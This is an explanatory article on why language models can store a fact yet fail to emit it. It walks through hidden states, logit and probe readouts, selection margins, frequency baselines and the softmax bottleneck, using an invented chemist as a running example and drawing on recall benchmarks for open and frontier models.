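# Why a language model can hold a fact and still rank the answer token low

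## What "knowing a fact" can mean inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are the units of its vocabulary, such as short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its predictions fit an enormous amount of text. The weights come to store facts as a by-product, because a network can hardly predict the end of "The capital of France is" without having stored something about France. The trained model can then answer many factual questions without a document or search engine, which researchers call closed-book question answering.

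Language models get many factual questions wrong. Suppose an invented chemist, Odile Ferrand, was born in Lyon, but a model says she was born in Paris. The model may still have learned the right answer. For errors like this one, researchers can sometimes recover the right answer from the numbers the model computed while producing the wrong one, and sometimes a different prompt gets the right answer from the same weights. Whether the model "knows" where Ferrand was born therefore depends on what "knows" means, which in turn depends on how the model produces an answer.

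### From the prompt to a ranking of tokens

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A fixed program called the tokenizer splits the question into tokens, and an embedding table gives each token a starting vector. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps for Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The smallest version has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, and the largest has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192. Later models differ in size and layer design but follow the same outline.

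The vector at one token position after a given layer is the *hidden state*. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, which is how anything about Odile Ferrand reaches the end of the question. The other part, a small network called an MLP, works on each position separately, and interpretability researchers often credit it with looking up stored facts. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result as a running sum:

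$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the attention part and the MLP of layer $k$ add, and $h_L$ is the hidden state after the last layer. People also call this running sum the residual stream. What an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

The model predicts the next token from the hidden state at the last position of the prompt. It first normalises that state, which in Llama-2 means dividing the vector by the root mean square of its entries. Apart from a learned rescaling of the individual entries, every normalised state has the same length, which is 64 for a vector of 4,096 numbers. Multiplying the whole final state by ten would therefore not change the prediction. The prediction depends on how large each contribution to the state is relative to the rest.

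The model then multiplies the normalised state by the *unembedding matrix*, also called the readout, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the state with a token's row is that token's *logit*, its raw score. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Softmax keeps the order of the tokens, so a token's *rank* is the same by logit as by probability.

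Suppose "Paris" gets a logit of 17.2 and "Lyon" 15.9. The difference of 1.3 makes "Paris" about 3.7 times as probable, say 55% against 15%. If the model always takes the top token (greedy decoding), it answers "Paris" every time. If it samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, it picks "Lyon" about once in seven tries. A user who sees only the greedy answer cannot tell whether "Lyon" ranked second or twenty-thousandth.

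After choosing a token, the model appends it to the text and runs again. Many answers take several tokens, and a tokenizer might well split "Lyon" into "Ly" and "on". The first step then compares the scores of "Paris" and "Ly". The *answer token* is therefore the first token of the correct answer, as tokenized at that place in the prompt, and the *competitor* is the highest-scoring other token.

Some evidence supports focusing on the first token of an answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertain Llama-3.1 8B was at each token of its answers to trivia questions. Uncertainty peaked at the first token, where it separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the average uncertainty over the whole answer did. Uncertainty at the second and third tokens was much less informative. However, when Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in a separate paper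 with the same main title, corrected first tokens by editing hidden states, most of the full answers stayed wrong.

### One vector, many contents

Just before the model answers, its hidden state has to support the word "Lyon" and plausibly also reflects that the question is about Odile Ferrand, that the answer should be a city, that the city is probably French, that the conversation is in English, and that a short reply fits better than a long one. All of this is represented in one list of a few thousand numbers, so the answer is one component among many and may be small.

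A common picture treats a hidden state as roughly a weighted sum of directions, where each piece of information has its own direction and the weight is its current strength. The superposition hypothesis adds that models use more of these directions than the space has dimensions. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so measuring one also picks up a little of others. Barez and colleagues treat both ideas as working hypotheses. Probes and steering experiments support the first for many concepts, but Barez and colleagues also list representations that do not fit it, such as features that several interacting subspaces share.

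Llama-2's unembedding matrix has 32,000 token rows in a space of 4,096 dimensions. That space can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, so some rows must overlap. Strengthening the part of a state that favours "Lyon" will therefore generally change the scores of other tokens too, possibly including "Paris".

The *logit lens* is a common tool for reading hidden states. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the hidden state of an earlier layer, as though the network ended there. This gives a ranking of tokens at each layer, so we can see where "Lyon" moves up or down.

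A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states to predict a label, such as which city is the correct answer. If it predicts well for people who weren't in its training data, the states contain information about the label, though later layers may not use it.

### Four senses of "know"

Philosophers have long disagreed about how to define knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares the standard philosophical definitions with the way language-model research uses the word, identifies inconsistencies and gaps, and reports a survey of 100 philosophers and computer scientists about which definitions they preferred. When diagnosing a wrong answer, it is easier to ask about four separate conditions than to ask whether the model "knows" the fact.

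| Condition | For Odile Ferrand | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | Training left her birthplace in the weights | Only indirectly, from what the weights make the model do |
| Decodable | A hidden state lets a lens or probe pick out "Lyon" | Compare the reader's success with its success under controls |
| Elicited | Some prompt gets "Lyon" out of the model | Try other prompts, such as the opening of her biography |
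| Emitted | The direct question gets "Lyon" | Ask |

A model can meet one of these conditions and fail the next. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) demonstrates this most clearly for the first two. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with one biography per person and the sentences always in the same order. The models memorised the text almost perfectly. After further training on questions and answers about half the people, their accuracy on questions about the other half was 9.7%.

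A probe on the model's last layer identified a person's employer only about 2% of the time at earlier points in the biography, but nearly 100% of the time at the token right before the employer's name. The model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences rather than to the person. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, the probe could identify the attributes right after the person's name, and accuracy on the questions rose to 96.6%.

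In the first set of models, the fact was in the weights but not decodable at the name. It was decodable elsewhere, after enough of the memorised text, and that same text would also elicit it. A claim that a fact is decodable must therefore specify where and by what reader, and the four conditions are not strictly ordered. Ruscio and Thompson similarly describe readability as what a specified reader can decode, and decline to treat it as evidence of belief.

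These were small models trained on artificial text, but later work found the same dependence on varied wording in ordinary pretrained models. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters. Models trained on a fact in two fixed formats often repeated it without answering the question. Counting these responses as correct raised accuracy by 26 to 28 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 points after training on 24 varied examples.

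The same experiments suggest that a fact can remain in a model after the model can no longer answer questions with it. O'Neill and colleagues taught the four-billion-parameter model twenty facts in a row, then examined the earlier facts for which it now failed every test question. In the median case, the sentence stating the fact kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned it. This trace in the weights can fall well short of a usable fact, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that later training had erased the fact.

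A probe can sometimes identify a correct answer that the model doesn't generate even in 1,000 attempts. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defined knowledge as ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, and compared rankings based on the model's output probabilities with rankings from a probe. The study tested three open models of seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, drawing 1,000 answers per question. For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the true answer above every wrong candidate although none of the 1,000 samples contained it.

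That number is striking, but the probe read hidden states that the model produced with a candidate answer already in its input. It scored "Lyon" after someone had supplied "Lyon", which is easier than finding the word in the hidden state beforehand. Also, all 1,000 samples answered the same wording of the question. The result shows that an answer can be decodable even when the model practically never emits it, but it doesn't show whether another prompt would have elicited the answer.

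Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied whether models have encoded facts that they fail to recall, in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested models only through prompts, so they could include frontier models whose weights are not public. They counted a fact as encoded if the model, given the source passage up to the point where the answer appears, could continue it correctly or answer a question placed at the end. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without the passage, and without writing out any reasoning first, the models failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. A *recall failure* is a case where another test shows that the model has stored a fact but a direct question does not bring it out.

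Some of that gap comes from the scoring. A fact counted as "encoded" if the model succeeded once on either passage-based task, but it counted as "known" only if the model succeeded on four questions, two of which ran backwards from the answer to the subject. Even on the forward questions alone, GPT-5 still missed about 17% of the facts it had encoded. This is good evidence that what can be elicited from frontier models differs from what they emit. There is much less public evidence about what their hidden states contain, because reading a hidden state requires access to the model's internals, and most of the published work uses open models of up to about 70 billion parameters.

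### Absent, too weak, or outscored

When the answer token ranks low in the Odile Ferrand example, is the answer absent from the final hidden state, present but too weak, or outscored by something else?

If the fact is absent from the state, the state would have been the same had she been born in Lille. If it is present but weak, the state supports "Lyon", but less than it supports the right city in questions the model answers correctly. "Lyon" may also get as much support as a correct answer normally does while "Paris" gets more, perhaps because "Paris" is the more common word or because much else in the state points to a famous French city. Weak support for "Lyon" and strong support for "Paris" can both contribute to the same error, because the first token depends on the answer token's logit minus the competitor's, which Ruscio and Thompson call the selection margin.

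Calderon and colleagues argue that a missing fact calls for more training data or a larger model, whereas a recall failure calls for changes to later training or to how the model uses computation when it answers. In their tests, when allowed to reason first, the strongest reasoning models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Reasoning helped far less often with facts that had failed the encoding test.

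## Checking from a model's outputs whether it holds the answer

When a model answers that Odile Ferrand was born in Paris, the easiest way to find out whether it has also stored Lyon as her birthplace is to ask it more questions. Most such tests need only the model's text output, but some also need its token probabilities. Calderon and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot get these probabilities for most proprietary models.

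### Deciding what counts as "Lyon"

A ranking of tokens is not yet a ranking of answers. Tokenizers often have one token for a word with a space before it and another for the same word without the space. Capitals and alternative names add more. Suppose a model has a single token for each form in this table, and gives them these probabilities as the first token of its answer:

| Form of the name | Lyon | Paris |
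|---|---|---|
| With a leading space | 14% | 30% |
| Without the space | 9% | 4% |
| With a leading space, all capitals | 3% | 1% |
| With a leading space, older English spelling "Lyons" | 7% | none |
| Total | 33% | 35% |

If every other token gets less than 1%, the four forms of Lyon rank second, third, fourth and sixth. Someone who looked up only the form without the space would report a probability of 9%, although the model starts its answer with some form of Lyon a third of the time. Only one token can start the answer, so the probabilities of the forms can be added.

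The probabilities of the competitor's different forms must also be added together. Lyon's 33% total beats the 30% of the single top token, but Paris's forms total 35%. The selection margin between the two best tokens is ln(14/30), or −0.76, while the gap between the merged answers is only ln(33/35), or −0.06. Lyon is therefore much closer to winning than the selection margin indicates, even though greedy decoding gives "Paris" every time.

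Names of several tokens are harder to check. If the tokenizer splits Lyon into "Ly" and "on", the probability of the whole name is the probability of "Ly" times the probability of "on" after "Ly". The probability of "Ly" alone also includes Lynchburg and Lyme Regis. New Orleans is a worse case, because a high rank for "New" could equally come from New York. The model may also start with "She" or "the" and name the city later, and then the rank of the city's first token doesn't show whether the model holds the fact. It is best to write down the accepted forms before looking at the ranking, since afterwards it is tempting to add whichever form ranked high.

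Calderon and colleagues sampled whole answers and had Gemini-2.5-Pro grade them instead of using token probabilities, partly because their answers run to several tokens. The grader then has to judge whether an alias is correct. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same answers, it accepted "Akshardham" for the temple complex Swaminarayan Akshardham, which Gemini had marked as partially correct. Gemini accepted "Kasur" for "Kasur District", which GPT-5 marked as partially correct. The two graders agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 answers, so such cases hardly affect the totals, but they can change the result for a single fact.

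### The top token and the top k

Top-1 accuracy is the share of questions for which the model's first choice is right. It measures what a user gets under greedy decoding, but a wrong first choice counts the same whether the answer ranked second or far down the list. One extension is to count how often the answer is among the k highest-ranked tokens.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, called this measure Hits@k and applied it to nine open models, from Qwen2-1.5B to Qwen2-72B. The questions covered films, books and general facts from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia. For Llama3-8B on DBpedia, the main text reports 17.2% at k = 1 and 57.9% at k = 5. But the paper's detailed results for k = 5 are lower, ranging from 36.9% for the rarest entities to 48.3% for the most common. At k = 100, out of a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the model scored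 between 87% and 91%.

Tao and colleagues concluded that models hold far more facts than their accuracy shows, but their scoring rule gives reason to doubt this. They counted a hit if any of the top k tokens shared three consecutive characters with the answer. By this rule "beyond" is a hit for "Lyon", while "Ly", the correct first token under some tokenizers, is a miss. When 100 tokens are checked against a long answer, some will match by chance. The paper doesn't report a hit rate for deliberately mismatched answers, which would show how many hits to expect by chance.

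Even with exact matching, an answer could rank high just because it fits the question. In the paper's opening example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but gives a high probability to Olympia. It could do so if it had stored only that Olympia is a city in Washington, not that it is the capital. Likewise, "Lyon" might rank third for almost anyone with a French name. One way to check is to ask the same question about other people with French-sounding names, including made-up people. If "Lyon" ranks just as high for them, its rank is no evidence that the model has stored anything about Ferrand.

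In the same study, Tao and colleagues told models to reply "unsure" if they didn't know the answer, and more than half of Llama3-8B's replies on DBpedia were "unsure", blank or otherwise uninformative. They then skipped such tokens, added the highest-ranked remaining token to the prompt and let the model continue. Llama3-70B's accuracy on common DBpedia entities rose from 11.2% to 23.0%, while Mistral-7B's rose only from 16.5% to 16.7%. Some of the gain may come from lucky guesses, since this method forces models to answer. Still, for some models, an "unsure" reply is weak evidence that the fact is missing.

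### Asking again, and asking differently

Repeated sampling works without access to probabilities. If a model gives the right answer with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An answer with a probability of 1% turns up in eight samples about 8% of the time, and in 1,000 samples almost always. One correct sample is weak evidence that the model holds the answer, because a model that picked evenly among ten French cities would produce "Lyon" at least once in eight samples 57% of the time. It would produce "Lyon" in five or more of the eight less than once in 2,000 attempts, which is a good reason to require a majority. But a model that makes the same guess every time could still pass that test. Failing to produce the answer is also weak evidence that the model lacks it, since Gekhman and colleagues found that a probe can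 favour an answer that 1,000 samples never contain.

Rewording the question tests whether an error depends on the wording. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to the source text with more conversational versions, and found no significant difference in 104 comparisons across 13 models. However, both versions were clear English questions, and a model could still recall some facts under only one wording even if its overall success rates were equal.

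A much bigger change is to replace the question with the start of the text from which the model learned the fact. In Allen-Zhu and Li's 2023 experiments, models trained on one biography per person memorised the facts but could rarely answer questions about them, even after fine-tuning on example questions. The exception was birth dates, which the models got right 33% of the time because the date always came directly after the name. A larger model, 1,350 passes over each biography and many different fine-tuning settings did not solve the problem. Testing these models only with questions would have missed almost all the facts, though the models could produce nearly every one by continuing the biographies.

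Changing the original training data worked much better. Besides varying the biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li tried mixing questions and answers about half the people into training from the start. Accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, even with a single biography per person. Including varied biographies of some people, whom they called celebrities, also improved answers about people with only one biography. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues adapt the same dataset and also treat varied text as crucial for learning a fact rather than memorising a passage.

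### Facts that frontier models store but fail to recall

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark, WikiProfile, around the difference between continuing a text and answering a question. Each fact comes with ten prompts: two that include the source passage, four questions without it, and multiple-choice versions of those four. The models answered every prompt eight times with thinking (writing out intermediate steps before the answer) and eight times without. A model passed a prompt if more than half of its gradable answers were right. In total, the models produced about 4.5 million answers.

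For the encoding test, which uses the passage, only the answers without thinking count. A fact is an encoding failure if the model passes neither this test nor the full set of four plain questions, with or without thinking. Calderon and colleagues count it as lost to recall if the model passes the encoding test but fails the plain questions even with thinking. The 13 models included four from Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, five from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 series, and four sizes of Google's open Gemma3. Results for five of them show the pattern, as percentages of all facts:

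| Model | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemma3-27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma3-1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

With thinking, the share of facts that Gemini-3-Pro had encoded but failed to recall fell from 26% to 11%, and GPT-5's share fell from 34% to 12%. GPT-5.2's share was higher, at 17.6% with thinking, and recall failures made up 72% of the facts it never got right. The figures with thinking slightly understate recall failures, because a fact counts as recalled if the model passed with or without thinking, and thinking occasionally turns a right answer into a wrong one.

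Calderon and colleagues also argue that making a model larger increases what it stores without necessarily improving recall. As the Gemma3 models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts they failed to encode fell from 85% to 23%, while the share they encoded but failed to recall rose from 13% to 32%. But the larger models had encoded more facts, so there were more they could fail to recall. As a percentage of the facts each model had encoded, direct recall increased with size across the four Gemma3 models, from about 6% to 24%, 37% and 47%.

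A fact's popularity affects recall much more than encoding. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% from the popular pages and 63.3% from the obscure ones. Thinking helped most with obscure facts, adding 20.1 points, compared with 11.3 for popular ones. For frontier models and Wikipedia facts, a lack of stored knowledge now looks like a minor part of the explanation for errors about rare facts, although earlier research usually blamed it.

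The experiments on synthetic biographies suggest one reason for the popularity gap, since obscure facts probably appear in fewer different wordings. If so, the better post-training that Calderon and colleagues propose may not improve recall of all these facts. Allen-Zhu and Li warned that fine-tuning is often too late. But thinking recovers many of the facts that frontier models fail to recall directly, so those facts, at least, are still accessible.

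### Multiple choice and the direction of the question

In WikiProfile, a direct question asks for the name that comes later in the source passage, and a reverse question asks for the earlier one. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse questions. All but one of the models recalled more on direct questions. Researchers call this the reversal curse. A model that has learned "A is B" often can't name A when asked about B.

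When given four options to choose from, however, the models did about as well on reverse questions as on direct ones, and nine of the 13 did better on the reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have the association in both directions and have trouble only producing the name.

Blind guessing can't explain this result. Guessing among four options gets at least five out of eight right only about 3% of the time, and the study shuffled the options so that favouring one position wouldn't help. Elimination is harder to rule out. One reverse question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and Friends Again is one of the four options. The matching direct question asks for the bassist, and two of the wrong options are a guitarist and a drummer who had played in Friends Again. A model that can eliminate two options on each question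 and guesses between the other two gets at least five right 36% of the time.

The answers to reverse questions are often the titles of the Wikipedia pages, so a model that preferred the most familiar name would do well on them. Success at multiple choice therefore shows that a model can tell the answer from these particular alternatives, which takes some information about the fact, but less than producing the name would. A wrong choice doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, because the model must also match the answer to the right option letter.

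### Whether thinking recalls a fact or works it out

If a model gets to "Lyon" only after thinking, it may have recalled the birthplace, inferred it from other facts, or produced more varied answers until one was right. Calderon and colleagues tested the last possibility by measuring consistency. More variety should raise the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct, but not the chance that nearly all of them are. Thinking raised both in the Gemini models and the GPT-5 family, which their developers trained to think before answering. In the three larger Gemma3 models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, thinking made at least one correct answer more likely but reduced consistency, so a correct answer after thinking is much weaker evidence that they had stored the fact.

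Inference is harder to rule out. For example, one question asks where Oasis played their first gig. A model could infer the answer, the Boardwalk club, by recalling that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. Calderon and colleagues think recall is the better explanation for most cases, because the facts they tested require only one step and because thinking enabled models to answer correctly for fewer than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. They acknowledge that the second argument is incomplete, since a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

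Synthetic biographies could separate the two explanations. Allen-Zhu and Li drew each person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer independently, so none of them can be inferred from the others. If a model trained on such biographies missed a birthplace when asked directly but reliably found it by thinking, the model could not have worked out the birthplace from the person's other details.

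### Whether a correct answer comes from memory

A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored Lindgren's birthplace, or it may have relied on her Swedish-sounding name. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) built datasets that separate these cases for three older open models, GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2.

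The researchers first excluded completions that weren't facts, such as "the" or "with". They then treated a prediction as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the same statement, and as guesswork if it appeared for only one. Confident predictions could still come from a shortcut, so they checked for three kinds. The prediction might overlap with the subject's name. The model might associate the name with the predicted place, which they tested by asking where the name is common. Or the wording alone might produce the prediction, which they tested by replacing the subject with a generic word such as "She". They counted a prediction as exact recall only if it was correct, confident and free of these shortcuts, and its subject was popular enough on Wikipedia for the model to have plausibly memorised the fact.

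Some of the heuristic cases look like knowledge because the model gives the same answer across paraphrases. In an earlier version of the study, Saynova and colleagues report that GPT-2 XL gave Ukraine as Serok Nuvrome's country of citizenship under six wordings and Canada as Balo Windhair's under five. Both names came from a fantasy name generator, so agreement across paraphrases doesn't by itself show that a model has stored anything about the person.

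This matters for research on where models store facts. Such studies often use the CounterFact dataset. GPT-2 XL completes 1,209 of its statements correctly, but Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of these completions probably relied on heuristics and that 365 were unlikely to be memorised because their subjects were too obscure. They also found that exact recall depended most on MLPs in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name, while late MLPs at the last position of the prompt played a critical role in guesses and heuristic answers. Saynova and colleagues say that the filters miss some questionable cases, so the labels are more reliable for groups of examples than for any single one.

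The same doubt applies to WikiProfile's encoding test, because a passage gives a model much more information than a name does. Calderon and colleagues tried to select answers that nobody could guess from the passage. Gemma3-1B passed the encoding test for only 14% of the facts, so a weak model can't infer most of the answers from the passages. A stronger model could still infer more from the same text. Any fact it inferred would count as encoded, and if it then failed the plain questions, the study would overstate its recall failures. Testing a model on passages about events after its training ended would give an estimate of how often this happens. For Odile Ferrand, the equivalent check is to replace her name in her biography with an invented one and cut the text off just before the birthplace. If the model still continues with "Lyon", the other details in the passage were enough to produce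 it.

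## How the final layer scores the answer token

Suppose a model answers "Paris" to the question about Odile Ferrand, although its answers to other prompts suggest that it has stored "Lyon". If the model is open, we can compare the two names' scores using one final hidden state and two rows of the unembedding matrix. For simplicity, we treat each name as a single token.

### Support and row length

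Let $h$ be the normalised final hidden state and $w_v$ the row of token $v$, so that the token's logit is $z_v = h \cdot w_v$. Dividing the row by its own length gives $u_v$, which has the same direction and a length of one, so

$$z_v = (h \cdot u_v)\,\lVert w_v \rVert$$

The first factor is how far the state extends along the row's direction. For the answer token, this is called the *answer support*. The second factor is the row's length, which is fixed after training, so a token's logit can differ between two prompts only if the first factor differs.

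With $a$ for the answer token and $b$ for the competitor, the selection margin is

$$M = z_a - z_b = h \cdot (w_a - w_b)$$

Ruscio and Thompson look for the competitor only among tokens that contain an unaccented Latin letter or a digit. This excludes punctuation, but it also excludes city names written in Cyrillic or Chinese script.

For a worked example, take a state with 4,096 dimensions and a length of 64, as in the smallest Llama-2 model if we ignore the learned rescaling. Suppose the two names have these values:

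| | Lyon | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 12 | 12.5 |
| Row length | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Logit | 18 | 18.75 |

The margin is −0.75, so "Paris" is about 2.1 times as probable as "Lyon". Both supports are far below 64, the maximum possible for any token with a state of this length.

Row length matters as much as support. If the row for "Paris" were 1.4 long instead of 1.5, its logit would be 17.5 and "Lyon" would score higher with the same hidden state. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) noted in *Stolen Probability* that infrequent words often had shorter rows in the small language models of the time. A rare answer with a short row needs more support than a common competitor to reach the same logit.

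Logits computed this way are worth checking against the model's own output, because common software returns a last hidden state that is already normalised. In an earlier version of their study, Ruscio and Thompson normalised it again, which applied the learned rescaling twice. Depending on the model, the top token they computed matched the model's actual top token for only 16–88% of test prompts. After they corrected the error, it matched for 96–100%.

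### How much more support "Lyon" needs

If the rows for "Lyon" and "Paris" were perpendicular, raising the support for "Lyon" would leave the score of "Paris" unchanged, and an increase of just over 0.5 would be enough. But rows for two French cities probably overlap. Suppose the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3. Raising the support for "Lyon" by $\delta$ then adds $1.5\delta$ to its logit, and also adds $0.3 \times 1.5\delta = 0.45\delta$ to the logit of "Paris". The new margin is

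$$-0.75 + 1.05\,\delta$$

so "Lyon" overtakes "Paris" when $\delta$ exceeds 0.714. That is about 1.1% of the state's length. The change also makes the state slightly longer, but normalising it again would shrink all logits by the same factor and leave their order alone.

An even smaller change would be enough if it also lowered the score of "Paris". The most efficient direction is the difference between the two rows, $w_a - w_b$, which has length 1.77 in this example. Moving the state by $0.75/1.77$, or about 0.42, along that direction gives the two names equal scores.

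Ruscio and Thompson use the same algebra to predict whether a particular edit can work. They set the answer support to a target $T$ that is typical of questions the model gets right. Afterwards, the original competitor's lead over the answer is

$$e = z_b + (T - h\cdot u_a)(u_a \cdot w_b) - T\,\lVert w_a \rVert$$

If $e$ is positive, the competitor still scores higher. With a target of 12.6, "Lyon" reaches 18.9 but "Paris" rises to 19.02. With a target of 13, "Lyon" reaches 19.5, above "Paris" at 19.2.

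A negative $e$ doesn't guarantee that the answer token ranks first, because a third token may score higher. Suppose "Marseille" has a logit of 18.6 and a row of length 1.5 whose cosine with the row for "Lyon" is 0.8. Raising the support for "Lyon" by 0.8 brings its logit to 19.2, just above "Paris" at 19.11, but also raises "Marseille" to 19.56. The support for "Lyon" would have to increase by more than 2 for it to beat both.

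In some cases, extra support for the answer token can't move it above a competitor. Suppose the row for "Lyon" had a length of 1.5, the row for "Paris" had a length of 2, and the cosine between them were 0.8. Each unit of support for "Lyon" would then add 1.5 to its own logit and 1.6 to that of "Paris". To rank "Lyon" above "Paris", the state would have to change in a different direction, one that raises the logit for "Lyon" relative to that for "Paris".

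### The baseline and the prompt

A margin of −0.75 doesn't tell us whether the question itself favoured "Paris" or whether "Paris" was already ahead before the question made any difference. To separate these possibilities, Ruscio and Thompson average the normalised final states over many prompts. They then write the state for prompt $i$ as the average plus a deviation:

$$h_i = \bar{h} + \Delta h_i$$

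Because a logit is a dot product, it splits in the same way. Every token gets a *baseline* score from the average state and a *contextual* score from the deviation, and the margin is exactly the sum of a baseline margin and a contextual margin:

$$M_i = \bar{h}\cdot(w_a - w_b) + \Delta h_i\cdot(w_a - w_b)$$

The logits in the example could have come about like this:

| | Lyon | Paris | Lyon minus Paris |
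|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.0 | 11.0 | −2.0 |
| Contextual | 9.0 | 7.75 | +1.25 |
| Logit | 18.0 | 18.75 | −0.75 |

Here, the question about Ferrand shifted the scores towards "Lyon" by 1.25, but the baseline for "Paris" was 2 higher. If both baselines had been 10 and the total scores the same, the contextual scores would have been 8 for "Lyon" and 8.75 for "Paris", so the question would have shifted the scores towards "Paris". That would suggest a different problem, such as the model confusing Ferrand with a chemist from Paris.

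The split is exact, but its meaning depends on which prompts go into the average. An average over questions about French people would probably give "Paris" a higher baseline than an average over questions about film directors. The baseline also includes everything the prompts have in common, such as the three example questions that Ruscio and Thompson put before each prompt, so they also estimated it from neutral text and from the failed questions alone.

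A negative baseline margin is also partly expected, because the competitor is defined as the highest-scoring token other than the answer, and tokens with high baselines are more likely to score highest. The fact that "Paris" had a higher baseline than "Lyon" is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if someone had chosen "Paris" before looking at the scores.

### Why common tokens start ahead

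Much of the baseline may come from how common each token is. Ruscio and Thompson describe this by supposing that the rows share a *frequency direction* $r$, a vector of length one:

$$w_v = \beta_v\, r + s_v$$

Here $\beta_v$ tends to be larger for more frequent tokens, and $s_v$ is the rest of the row. If the average state extends $\bar{h}\cdot r$ along this direction, it adds $\beta_v(\bar{h}\cdot r)$ to token $v$'s score in every prompt. For example, if the average state extends 8 units along $r$, and $\beta$ is 0.5 for "Paris" and 0.3 for "Lyon", the frequency direction adds 4 to the score for "Paris" and 2.4 to the score for "Lyon". The difference accounts for 1.6 points of the 2-point lead in the example.

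To estimate the direction, Ruscio and Thompson counted tokens in a sample of Wikipedia text. They multiplied each row by how far its token's frequency was above or below the average, added up the results and scaled the sum to length one. The Wikipedia sample stands in for the models' much larger training data, so a token's frequency in training may differ.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes how training can lead the final layer's rows to share directions. At each position in the training text, the update pulls the row of the token that came next towards the hidden state and pushes all other rows away from it. "The" comes next very often, so its row gets many pulls. A rare name's row gets a few pulls and a very large number of small pushes, which it shares with the rows of other rare names.

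The logit formula also has no separate constant for each token, so a general preference for common tokens has to come from the hidden state and the rows. This preference helps on average, because when a prompt gives little evidence about the answer, a common token is more likely to be right than a rare one. He and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language models begin training by predicting tokens according to their overall frequency. The preference does harm when the prompt contains real but weak evidence for a rarer answer. However, it is unlikely to explain most wrong answers by itself, because Ruscio and Thompson found that removing the frequency direction alone rarely recovered the right answer.

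### Whether the matrix can rule out an answer

The unembedding matrix might also prevent some answers from ranking high, whatever the state contains. It computes tens of thousands of logits from a few thousand numbers, so it can't produce every possible combination of logits.

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) describes the *softmax bottleneck*, a limit that the size of the hidden state puts on the probabilities a model can produce. The true log-probabilities can be arranged in a table with a row for every possible context and a column for every token. A model with $d$-dimensional hidden states can only produce tables of logits with a rank of at most $d$, which means that every row is a weighted sum of the same $d$ patterns. Softmax allows one extra pattern, because adding the same number to all logits in a row doesn't change the probabilities. If the true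 table has a rank above $d+1$, the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context, however good its other layers are.

Yang and colleagues suspected that the true table had a very high rank, because the next word depends on context in many subtle ways. For example, "korea" is likely to follow "north" in an article on international politics but unlikely to in a textbook on US history. At the time, hidden states typically had a few hundred dimensions, while vocabularies had up to about 100,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues replaced the single softmax with a weighted average of several, which removes the limit on rank. On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, this reduced perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters.

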